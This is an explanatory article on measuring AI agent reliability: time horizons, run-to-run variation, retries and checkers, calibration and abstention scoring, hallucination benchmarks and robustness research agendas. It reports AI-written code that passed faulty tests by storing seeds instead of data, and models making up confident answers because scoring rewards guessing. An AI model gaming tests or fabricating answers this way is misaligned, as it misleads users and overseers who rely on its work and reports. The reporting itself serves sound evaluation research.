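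Ord's data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has skilled people do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to estimate how long each one takes. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied only on the rest.

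The constant-hazard model fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them was 0.25, compared with the 0.32 expected under a constant hazard. Ord compared the curves without a formal statistical test and judged that the constant-hazard model fitted about as well as METR's curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one.

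Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls. κ was below 1 for every AI model, which convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to drop the assumption of a constant rate. Ord puts typical values of κ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

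The choice of curve matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Its 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under a constant hazard rate, but two minutes under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord calculates that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the one METR's curve implies. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more short tasks to measure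 them.

Even the 50% horizons are rough. METR (2026) lowered those of recent models by up to 20% when it corrected a modelling mistake. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per human minute.

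A falling average failure rate does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. If half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, the average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, 72% success at one hour would mean only 4% at ten. The average failure rate therefore seems to fall, even though the rate is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves like METR's can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

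Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, four one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one four-hour run, so the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this suggests that the risk grows during a task.

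But this reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's experiments contradict that. Zhao gave gpt-oss-20b artificial problems in which a program could check every step. When Zhao asked for 96 steps instead of 48, accuracy on the first 48 fell by 31.5 percentage points. About half of the drop came from the longer lists the model had to consult. Zhao tested only two small open models on one kind of puzzle, so the size of the effect may not carry over to METR's tasks. The result is still a good reason not to predict success on a long task by multiplying success rates from short ones.

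### Why identical runs differ

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each word. The model gives every possible next word a score zᵢ and picks word i with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the model almost always picks the word with the highest score, so two runs on the same input at a temperature of zero should be identical.

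Even a model that always picks the highest-scoring word often gives different answers to the same request, because computers round numbers. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, which shifts the scores very slightly. This matters only when two words are nearly tied, but once the model has picked a different word, it continues from a different text, and the two answers can differ greatly. Answers may also change because the provider runs the request on another type of chip or updates the model without changing its name.

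An agent's results can also vary because its surroundings change. For example, a search may return different pages, or a tool may time out. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero but the simulated customer's to one, so an agent could face a different conversation each time. The Princeton team reports that larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, and suggests this is because larger models can choose from more ways of solving a task.

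Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of the arithmetic and reusing the same random numbers. This makes the system more consistent but no more accurate. If B's owner removed all its randomness, each task would have the same outcome every time, and on average eight of the ten would succeed. Pass^5 would rise from 0.33 to about 0.80, and pass@5 would fall to the same value. But a customer who worded the request slightly differently would in effect get a new random outcome, so a high pass^k on exact repeats is weak evidence of reliability unless the system also does well on variants of the request.

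### Retries, votes and checks

Retrying works well if failures are independent and someone can recognise a right answer. Five tries then raise B's success rate from 80% to more than 99.9%, while A gains nothing. Retrying helps little after an agent has refunded the wrong order, and Yao and colleagues point out that a customer-service agent has only one chance to serve its user.

The quality of the checker sets a ceiling. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, and that the system tries again until the checker accepts something. The accepted answer is right with probability

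p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.1, 97.6% of accepted answers are correct, however many retries the system gets. On a hard task with p = 0.1, only 53% are correct. The AI-written database that stored seeds instead of data is an extreme case. Its makers let the agents keep trying until they produced a program that the tests wrongly accepted.

Voting, which needs no checker, means having the system answer a question several times and taking the majority answer. On a yes-or-no question that the system gets right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent answers is right 94% of the time. If it gets the question right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time. Voting therefore moves the success rate on each task towards 100% or 0%, which makes the system more consistent across repeated attempts. It raises accuracy only if right answers were already in the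 majority on most tasks.

None of these calculations hold when attempts tend to fail on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of the *First Exam* questions right on one try and 97.9% right at least once in four. If its failures had been independent, four attempts would have solved almost every question, but nearly as many remained unsolved after four attempts as after one. A perfect checker with three retries would have raised the model's score by only 0.1 percentage points. Weaker models have more to gain, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 68.7% on one try to 83.6% in four.

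Using several models helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three variants combined. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such components. If two agents each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail on one task in 400, but if a shared weakness makes both fail on the same 4% of tasks, that rises to at least one in 25.

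A check therefore helps most when the checker and the system make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions and best on visual ones, while models showed nearly the opposite pattern. This suggests using people to check a model's interpretation of pictures, and a calculator or proof checker to check its arithmetic.

Letting a model reason longer before answering can also make it more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four tries at both low and high effort, but the share it solved all four times rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. The extra reasoning made it consistent on questions it could already answer some of the time. The gain depends heavily on the kind of question. With more effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for getting whole families of questions right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics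 and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions.

On long tasks, engineers can add checkpoints. When Zhao gave another small model the second half of a 48-step problem as a new task, its error rate fell back to its level on a short problem. The new task started from the correct halfway value, so engineers who use this method need a way to verify the intermediate result.

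### How many trials does a low failure rate take?

If a system fails at a rate q, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. A tester who has seen about 3,000 trials and no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, after n trials without a failure, the tester can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,740 trials in total to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

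Ordinary benchmarks are much too small to measure very low failure rates. Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, has 274 questions. Answering all of them correctly would show only that a model's failure rate on such problems is below about 1.1%. Mistakes in the benchmark also matter more when failures are rare. If one in 1,000 of the benchmark's answers is wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail about three times in 3,000 trials.

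A tester can easily reach 3,000 runs by repeating the same tasks, but those runs aren't 3,000 independent trials. If a system either always or never solves a given task, the tester learns no more from ten runs on each of 300 tasks than from one run on each. Three hundred clean runs are enough to support a failure rate below 1%. The tasks must also match the operational profile. Three thousand clean runs on the eight tasks that A can do don't measure how it performs on the other two.

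The cost is manageable for short tasks. Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents per conversation in 2024 for the agent and simulated customer together. At that price, the 3,000 conversations needed to test for a failure rate below one in a thousand would cost roughly $1,800, and the three million needed for a rate below one in a million would cost $1.8 million. For tasks that take a person a week, someone would have to write and check 3,000 of them. That would be close to 60 years of work for one person, even if writing each task took no longer than doing it.

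Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that any change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow calls for new tests of whatever it affects, because the old results may no longer apply. A company whose supplier updates its model every month would have to repeat the 3,000 trials each month.

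## Can a system tell when it is likely to fail?

Testing can rarely prove that an AI system's failures are rare enough to ignore, so it helps to know which tasks the system is likely to fail on. Suppose a clerk can check an invoice for £2 and catches every mistake, while each missed mistake costs £100. One AI assistant gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong but marks 100 as doubtful, including all 50 wrong ones. Checking those 100 costs £200. A second assistant gets only 30 wrong but marks none as doubtful, so its owner must either check everything for £2,000 or check nothing and lose £3,000. To match the first assistant's £200 without any checking, the second could make only two mistakes in 1,000 invoices.

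Rabanser and colleagues note that engineers in aviation and nuclear power similarly model in advance how a system may fail, and often have it enter a safe mode when its uncertainty passes a threshold.

### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose an agent states a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1 for each task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success, so a calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks on which it states 80%. To measure this, testers group N tasks into bins by confidence. If bin b holds n_b tasks, with an average confidence of c̄_b and a success rate of ȳ_b, the expected calibration error is

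ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Discrimination is how well the confidence scores rank successes above failures. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure:

AUROC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

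Brier error = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

An agent can't improve its expected Brier error by misreporting what it believes. If its true chance of success is p and it states c, the expected error is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c equals p.

A risk-coverage curve shows what happens if a user accepts only the work in which the agent is most confident. Coverage is the share of tasks the user accepts, and risk is the share of those that failed. With the tasks sorted from most to least confident, accepting the first k gives a coverage of k/N and

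risk(k) = (1/k) Σ (1 − yᵢ), summed over the first k tasks

The average of this risk over all values of k is the area under the curve.

Two hypothetical agents, C and D, each succeed on 70% of their tasks. Agent C always states a 70% chance of success. Agent D states 95% on every task it succeeds at and 30% on every task it fails.

| Measure | Agent C | Agent D | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
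| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier error | 0.21 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

System C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which work to accept, because about 30% will be wrong whatever share the user accepts. A user of system D can accept 70% of its work without a single failure, even though D is badly calibrated. D's problem is also easier to fix. Anyone with a record of its past results could read its 95% as 100% and its 30% as 0%, but relabelling C's confidence would not separate its successes from its failures.

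Weather forecasters use "reliability" to mean calibration. They plot stated chances of rain against how often it rained and call the plot a reliability diagram. When they split the Brier error into components, the "reliability" component is the average squared gap between stated and observed rates, so zero is perfect. In this sense C has perfect reliability, although it fails three tasks in ten.

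Princeton's *Methodology*, which explains the scores behind the four-part definition of reliability, defines the predictability score as 1 minus the Brier error. C gets 0.79 and D gets 0.97. But an agent that succeeded on 95% of tasks and always stated 95% confidence would get 0.95, almost as much as D, even though its confidence would be as useless as C's for sorting good work from bad. The score therefore partly rewards accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be independent of it. The AUROC, which Princeton reports separately, is more useful to someone who wants to sort an agent's work.

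### Handing over the doubtful cases

Abstention means declining to answer or act, or passing the case to a person. If a failure costs L and handing the case over costs h, the system should abstain when its expected loss from going ahead, (1 − c)L, is more than h. In other words, it should abstain when

c < 1 − h/L

With the invoice costs above, the threshold is 98%. Calibration matters because the rule uses a system's stated confidence as the actual probability that it is right. D's stated confidence never exceeds 95%, so every invoice would go to the clerk, including the 70% that D always gets right. An owner with enough past results could set a lower threshold by trial and error, but would have to do this again for each new system.

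Engineers can estimate a language model's confidence by checking the probability it gave to the words of its answer, asking it to state a percentage, or asking the question several times and seeing how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who asked more than once could have seen from the disagreement that the model was guessing. Repetition helps less with mistakes that a model makes every time, and most of the best model's remaining failures on *Humanity's First Exam* were of that kind.

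Conformal prediction turns such scores into a guarantee. It gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. For example, a company that sorts letters by department might accept a 10% chance that the set leaves out the right department.

1. Its engineers take 99 letters that they did not use in training, with the right department known for each.
2. They score each letter by how badly the right answer fitted, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right department.
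3. They put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n letters and an accepted miss rate of α, they take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new letter, they keep every department whose score is no higher than that cut-off.

If the 90th score is 0.8, the set includes every department the model gives a probability of at least 20%. A letter with 93% for billing gets a set of one, and the company can route it automatically. A letter with 55% for billing and 30% for refunds gets a set of two, so a person should read it.

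The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, as long as the new letter and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, which means that any order of the hundred letters was equally likely. The new letter's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With a poor model, however, the sets are so large that a person has to read nearly everything.

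The 90% is an average over all letters. It may not hold for one kind of letter, or for letters whose set contains only one department, which nobody reads. Suppose the sets contain the right department for 95% of typed letters and 45% of handwritten ones. If one letter in ten is handwritten, the average is 90%. If half are handwritten, it falls to 70%. The new letters are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the company could not tell this from the method's output. Engineers who know how the mix has changed can give the old handwritten letters more weight when they set the cut-off. They can also adjust the cut-off as errors are found, if someone learns the right departments soon enough.

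### Confidence when conditions change

Stated confidence can become unreliable in the same way under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data it meets in use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers of images, text and advertising clicks on data that differed increasingly from the training data. For some of the image tests, they added blur, noise and other distortions at five levels of severity. Accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores both got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used.

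Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides a model's scores by a single number T, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on unshifted data but was not enough under shift, as expected, because T had been fitted to the old conditions. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under shift on most measures, and about five networks were often enough. These were small classifiers by today's standards, and averaging five copies of a frontier language model would be very expensive.

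For a language model, a change from common subjects to rare ones is an important kind of shift. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to invent facts about it. This is a problem in medicine and law, where rare terms come up often and people consult a model because they can't judge the answer themselves. The tendency is also hard to test, since few people can write a trustworthy answer key for thousands of obscure concepts. *PhantomBench* avoids this difficulty by asking about concepts that do not exist, so any confident description is wrong. Models responded to these much as they did to rare real concepts.

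Later stages of training can also spoil calibration. In OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it had learned to predict text, but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues explain why learning to predict text tends to produce calibration. If raising or lowering all the model's high probabilities together improved its predictions of the training text, training would already have made that change. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and does not push the model toward calibration in this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model can get more reward for making up a plausible answer than for saying it doesn't know.

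### How scoring can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer the best-known account of why language models make things up, and it has two parts. The first concerns models trained only to predict text. They show that such a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice the error rate of a true-or-false classifier built from the same model. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the model cannot tell it from the 364 wrong dates and will probably write one of those. How often this happens depends on how much of the training text is about obscure facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

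This result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, but only for models that are calibrated in the sense above. Kalai and colleagues don't think invention is inevitable. A program that used a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything.

The second part explains why later training does not remove the habit. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better however small p is, even at 1 in 365 for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains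 made-up facts.

Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks and to state the new rule in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The explicit threshold matters because a cautious model and a bold one can judge their own knowledge equally well. Without a stated penalty, each is guessing what the examiner wants.

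The proof that guessing raises a model's expected score is sound but nearly trivial. Kalai and colleagues' larger claim is about what developers do, and they support it with a survey of benchmarks, not with an experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules. Even if every benchmark changed, models could keep guessing because human raters like confident answers. Guessing is also sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models independently, argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are worthwhile in tasks such as adding features to a program. Kalai and colleagues' proposal can allow for this, since setting the confidence threshold t to 0 restores ordinary scoring for any task where someone will check the result.

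Penalties for wrong answers create another problem, because a model can rank well by declining every question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis that takes off one point for each wrong answer. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

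### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience has become one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main ranking of models, so developers now have a reason to care about abstention. The original version had 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, such as the name of the county in an Arkansas court case. The model gets no search engine or other tools, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is

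wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

so it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

The rate varies widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Developers all face much the same benchmarks, so the usual scoring can't fully explain why some models guess so much more than others.

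The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that answered every question and got 99% right would have a rate of 100%, because all its failures would be wrong answers, while a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also gives accuracy and a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together with the October figures, these allow a fuller comparison. Several entries in the table are approximate because they come from subtracting or dividing rounded numbers. The last column ignores partly right answers.

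| Model and reasoning effort | Right, % of questions | Wrong, % of questions | Hallucination rate, % | Wrong, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 79 | 12 | 57 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 65 | 17 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Because of rounding, Claude Fable 5.2's rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, which is at least as high as Claude Opus 5.5's. Fable still gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more questions correctly and so has fewer occasions to guess. The best model for a given job depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable does better than the two Gemini models. Between three and four times, Carbon does best, and above four times Argon does. The order might change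 if the instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, because each model could then adjust how much it guesses.

A low rate is also weak evidence that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong. Argon declines or only partly answers about half of the questions. It may be declining the ones it would have failed, or many that it could have answered. To find out, a tester would have to make it answer those questions and count how many it got right. The test also does not record stated confidence, so it can't measure calibration in the sense of the ECE.

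The rate also depends on the settings and the questions. Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Argon's was 15% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, before the firm removed questions that had become too easy. On that earlier version, GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39% in 2025, while GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and an accuracy of 63% in September 2026. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 49% of all questions to 19%, a larger proportional drop than in the rate itself. The questions are all in English, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original set, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour related models.

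These figures don't measure how often ordinary answers contain made-up information, because people mostly ask easier questions and many products let the model search the web. Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%. A buyer can't compare two hallucination rates without knowing which questions the testers asked and what each rate is a percentage of.

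## What research programmes have been proposed?

Researchers working on dependable AI disagree about why today's systems fail. Some point to differences between training data and real-world conditions, and others to developers who measure little except accuracy. Reliability engineers lack the kind of failure records they have for pumps and aircraft, and some computer scientists think only mathematical proof can establish that a system is dependable. Each diagnosis has led to a research programme with its own methods and criteria for success.

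### Starting from robustness

Some early researchers used "robust" for nearly everything people want from AI. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) call AI robust if its benefits are "guaranteed". Their article first came out in 2015, alongside an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. The article divides computer science research into four areas. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure that these are the right requirements. Security keeps outsiders from manipulating the system, and control lets people correct it once it is running.

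A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible might empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Verification would not reveal a problem, because the robot meets its requirement, but the requirement itself isn't valid. Verification has become a research programme in its own right. NIST and European law now treat security separately from robustness.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) traces poor robustness to distribution shift. A cleaning robot may learn that harsh chemicals work well on factory floors and then use them in an office without detecting a problem. The paper defines success as a system often performing well on data that differs from its training data, and detecting when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. This definition of robustness includes what later researchers call predictability.

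One method they considered is importance weighting. If p₀(x) is how often an input x occurred in the old data and p*(x) is how often it occurs now, engineers give each old case a weight of p*(x)/p₀(x), so that the old data imitate the new. Take the assistant that fails on 5% of handwritten invoices and 0.1% of printed ones. When the share of handwritten invoices rises from 10% to 50%, each handwritten invoice in the old test set counts five times and each printed one counts 5/9 of a time. The weighted failure rate is

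0.1 × 5 × 5% + 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.1% = 2.55%

which is the rate the new customer will see. But if only one of 1,000 old invoices was handwritten, it would get a weight of 500, and the estimate would be about 50% or close to zero depending on whether the assistant happened to get that one right. The method also assumes that the right answer to a given input stays the same. A change in tax rules could break this assumption, and nobody could detect that without checked answers from the new data.

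Another of their proposals, training on many different kinds of data, is now normal practice, since developers train language models on huge and varied collections of text. Engineers still use importance weighting in conformal prediction, where they reweight old cases to match a new mix. The researchers also suggested testing whether a speech recogniser's confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech, and Ovadia and colleagues later ran similar tests on other kinds of data. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still calls distribution shift "a central research challenge".

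*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) separates known unknowns, which a system can reason about, from unknown unknowns, which its model of the world leaves out. A delivery robot can allow for uncertain traffic if its model includes traffic, but it can't plan for a street market that its map doesn't show. The paper's proposals include robust optimisation (choosing the action that does best under the worst plausible model), objectives that give extra weight to rare disasters, and anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. A later progress report, *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), lists anomaly detection with deep networks and the detection of near misses among the lessons learned since.

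Dietterich also broadened his idea of robustness. His talk *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* defines a robust system as one that stays "safe and successful" despite faulty sensors, wrong models, operators' mistakes, breakdowns in human teams and cyberattacks. This is close to what Avižienis and colleagues call dependability.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper by DeepMind researchers, uses "robustness" more narrowly. It describes small simulated worlds in which an agent earns rewards while a second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want. If the rewards match the hidden score but the agent still does badly, for instance because the layout has changed, the paper calls this a robustness problem. If the rewards and the hidden score differ, it calls this a specification problem.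 By this test, the AI-written database that kept seeds instead of data had a specification problem, because its tests rewarded something other than storing data.

In 2018 Ortega and Maini, writing for DeepMind, added a third category, assurance, which covers monitoring and controlling systems in use. Their post, quoted in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, offers the three categories as a way to sort research and doesn't propose a particular method. The categories spread beyond the company, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses them to introduce the field.

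Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, worry most about rare events and deliberate attacks. Self-driving cars, for example, have to recognise stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and ignore one printed on a shirt. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even enormous datasets don't cover such cases, and that matching human performance isn't enough, because people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. They propose simulated extreme events, tests that are hard even for humans, and defences against attacks other than invisibly small changes to an image. They put calibration and anomaly detection under a separate heading, monitoring.

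Researchers have taken up some of these proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models to attach calibrated confidence to free-form answers, and the Princeton team now asks agents to rate their confidence after each task. Rare disasters have proved harder to study. *Position* (2025) treats such disasters as inevitable in complex AI systems and defines them through a "robustness gap", in which a plan looks nearly optimal in the agent's model of the world but has a very different value in the real world. The definition is precise, but engineers would need to know what the agent's model leaves out to calculate the gap in advance.

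### Starting from reliability in the broad sense

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) at Google and Oxford treat robustness as one part of reliability. They borrow the term from engineering but define it as a model's ability "to work consistently across real-world settings". They attribute much of models' unreliability to research that tests them only on familiar data, or that improves one property at the expense of others. In their view, a reliable model does well on every kind of test at once, without special adjustment for each.

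They test for this with ten types of task on 40 datasets of images and text, in three groups:

- Uncertainty covers calibration, handing doubtful cases to a person, noticing inputs that belong to no known category, and reflecting people's disagreement about ambiguous images.
- Robust generalization covers accuracy on ordinary test data, on changed inputs (drawings of dogs after training on photographs) and on subgroups such as terriers.
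- Adaptation covers learning from a few examples, choosing which examples people should label, and judging uncertainty after seeing only a few.

The Plex models start from large networks trained on up to four billion images or hundreds of gigabytes of web text. Tran and colleagues then make two changes that add fairly little computation. Instead of training a full ensemble, they use several versions of a network that share most of their weights. They also replace the last layer with one that represents uncertainty better. In the text models, the new layer makes the network less confident about inputs far from its training examples.

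These changes roughly halved the image models' calibration error on ordinary test data and reduced it by a smaller proportion on shifted data. In a test of detecting unsupported chatbot requests, the type of request affected the scores more than the changes did. Plex scored an AUROC of 0.997 when the unsupported requests were on unrelated subjects, but only 0.890 when they were on familiar ones. The unmodified model scored 0.987 and 0.877. A bank's chatbot could therefore easily recognise a question about recipes as unsupported, but would have more trouble with a request for a type of account that the bank doesn't offer.

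Plex did worse on medical images. Its best version classified 90.0% of eye scans correctly, compared with 90.9% for an older type of network trained only on eye scans and 91.6% for an ensemble of such networks. Tran and colleagues suspect that eye scans look too unlike ordinary web photographs for the earlier training to help. On scans from a different group of patients, taken with different equipment, none of the models improved steadily as they referred more doubtful cases to a doctor. Past a certain point, they referred scans they had classified correctly and kept ones they had got wrong.

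Larger models and larger training sets generally improved the overall score. A single larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones that used similar compute. Across the image models, the correlation between training loss (how badly a model fits its training data) and the reliability score was −0.98, so models that fitted their training data better tended to be more reliable by this measure. The correlation was −0.97 for robustness alone and −0.76 for uncertainty.

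This is good evidence that scale helped these models, but weaker evidence about reliability in general. The score averages 139 measurements for images, many of them forms of accuracy, and the calibration measures were the exception to the pattern. Plex also only classifies inputs, and none of its ten task types tests whether repeated runs agree or how much harm a mistake would do.

Rabanser and colleagues fill both gaps for agents. Their definition of reliability adds consistency and safety to Plex's list and leaves out adaptation. They argue that developers improve what they measure, so benchmarks should repeat every task, reword instructions, rename data fields and make tools fail. Developers could then train agents for each part of reliability separately.

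Their research agenda lists questions that such benchmarks alone would not answer. On long tasks, small mistakes in an agent's notes or memory may grow into large ones. A programmer can return an ordinary program to a saved state, but an agent's state also includes its plans and inferences, and nobody has settled how much of this a checkpoint must save. When several agents work together, one can make something up that another then assumes is true, and voting may not correct the error.

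An AI model that monitors an agent may share the agent's weaknesses, while fixed rules are easier to verify but miss new kinds of failure. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for external signs of trouble, such as a sudden change in how often an agent calls its tools. They also want to know whether users judge an agent more accurately when they see its measured track record instead of its stated confidence. For whole industries, they propose incident databases like those in aviation, and reliability tests after every model update.

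The agenda's standard for success depends on whether a person checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time. Companies can adjust the scoring weights for their own purposes, though this makes their scores harder to compare.

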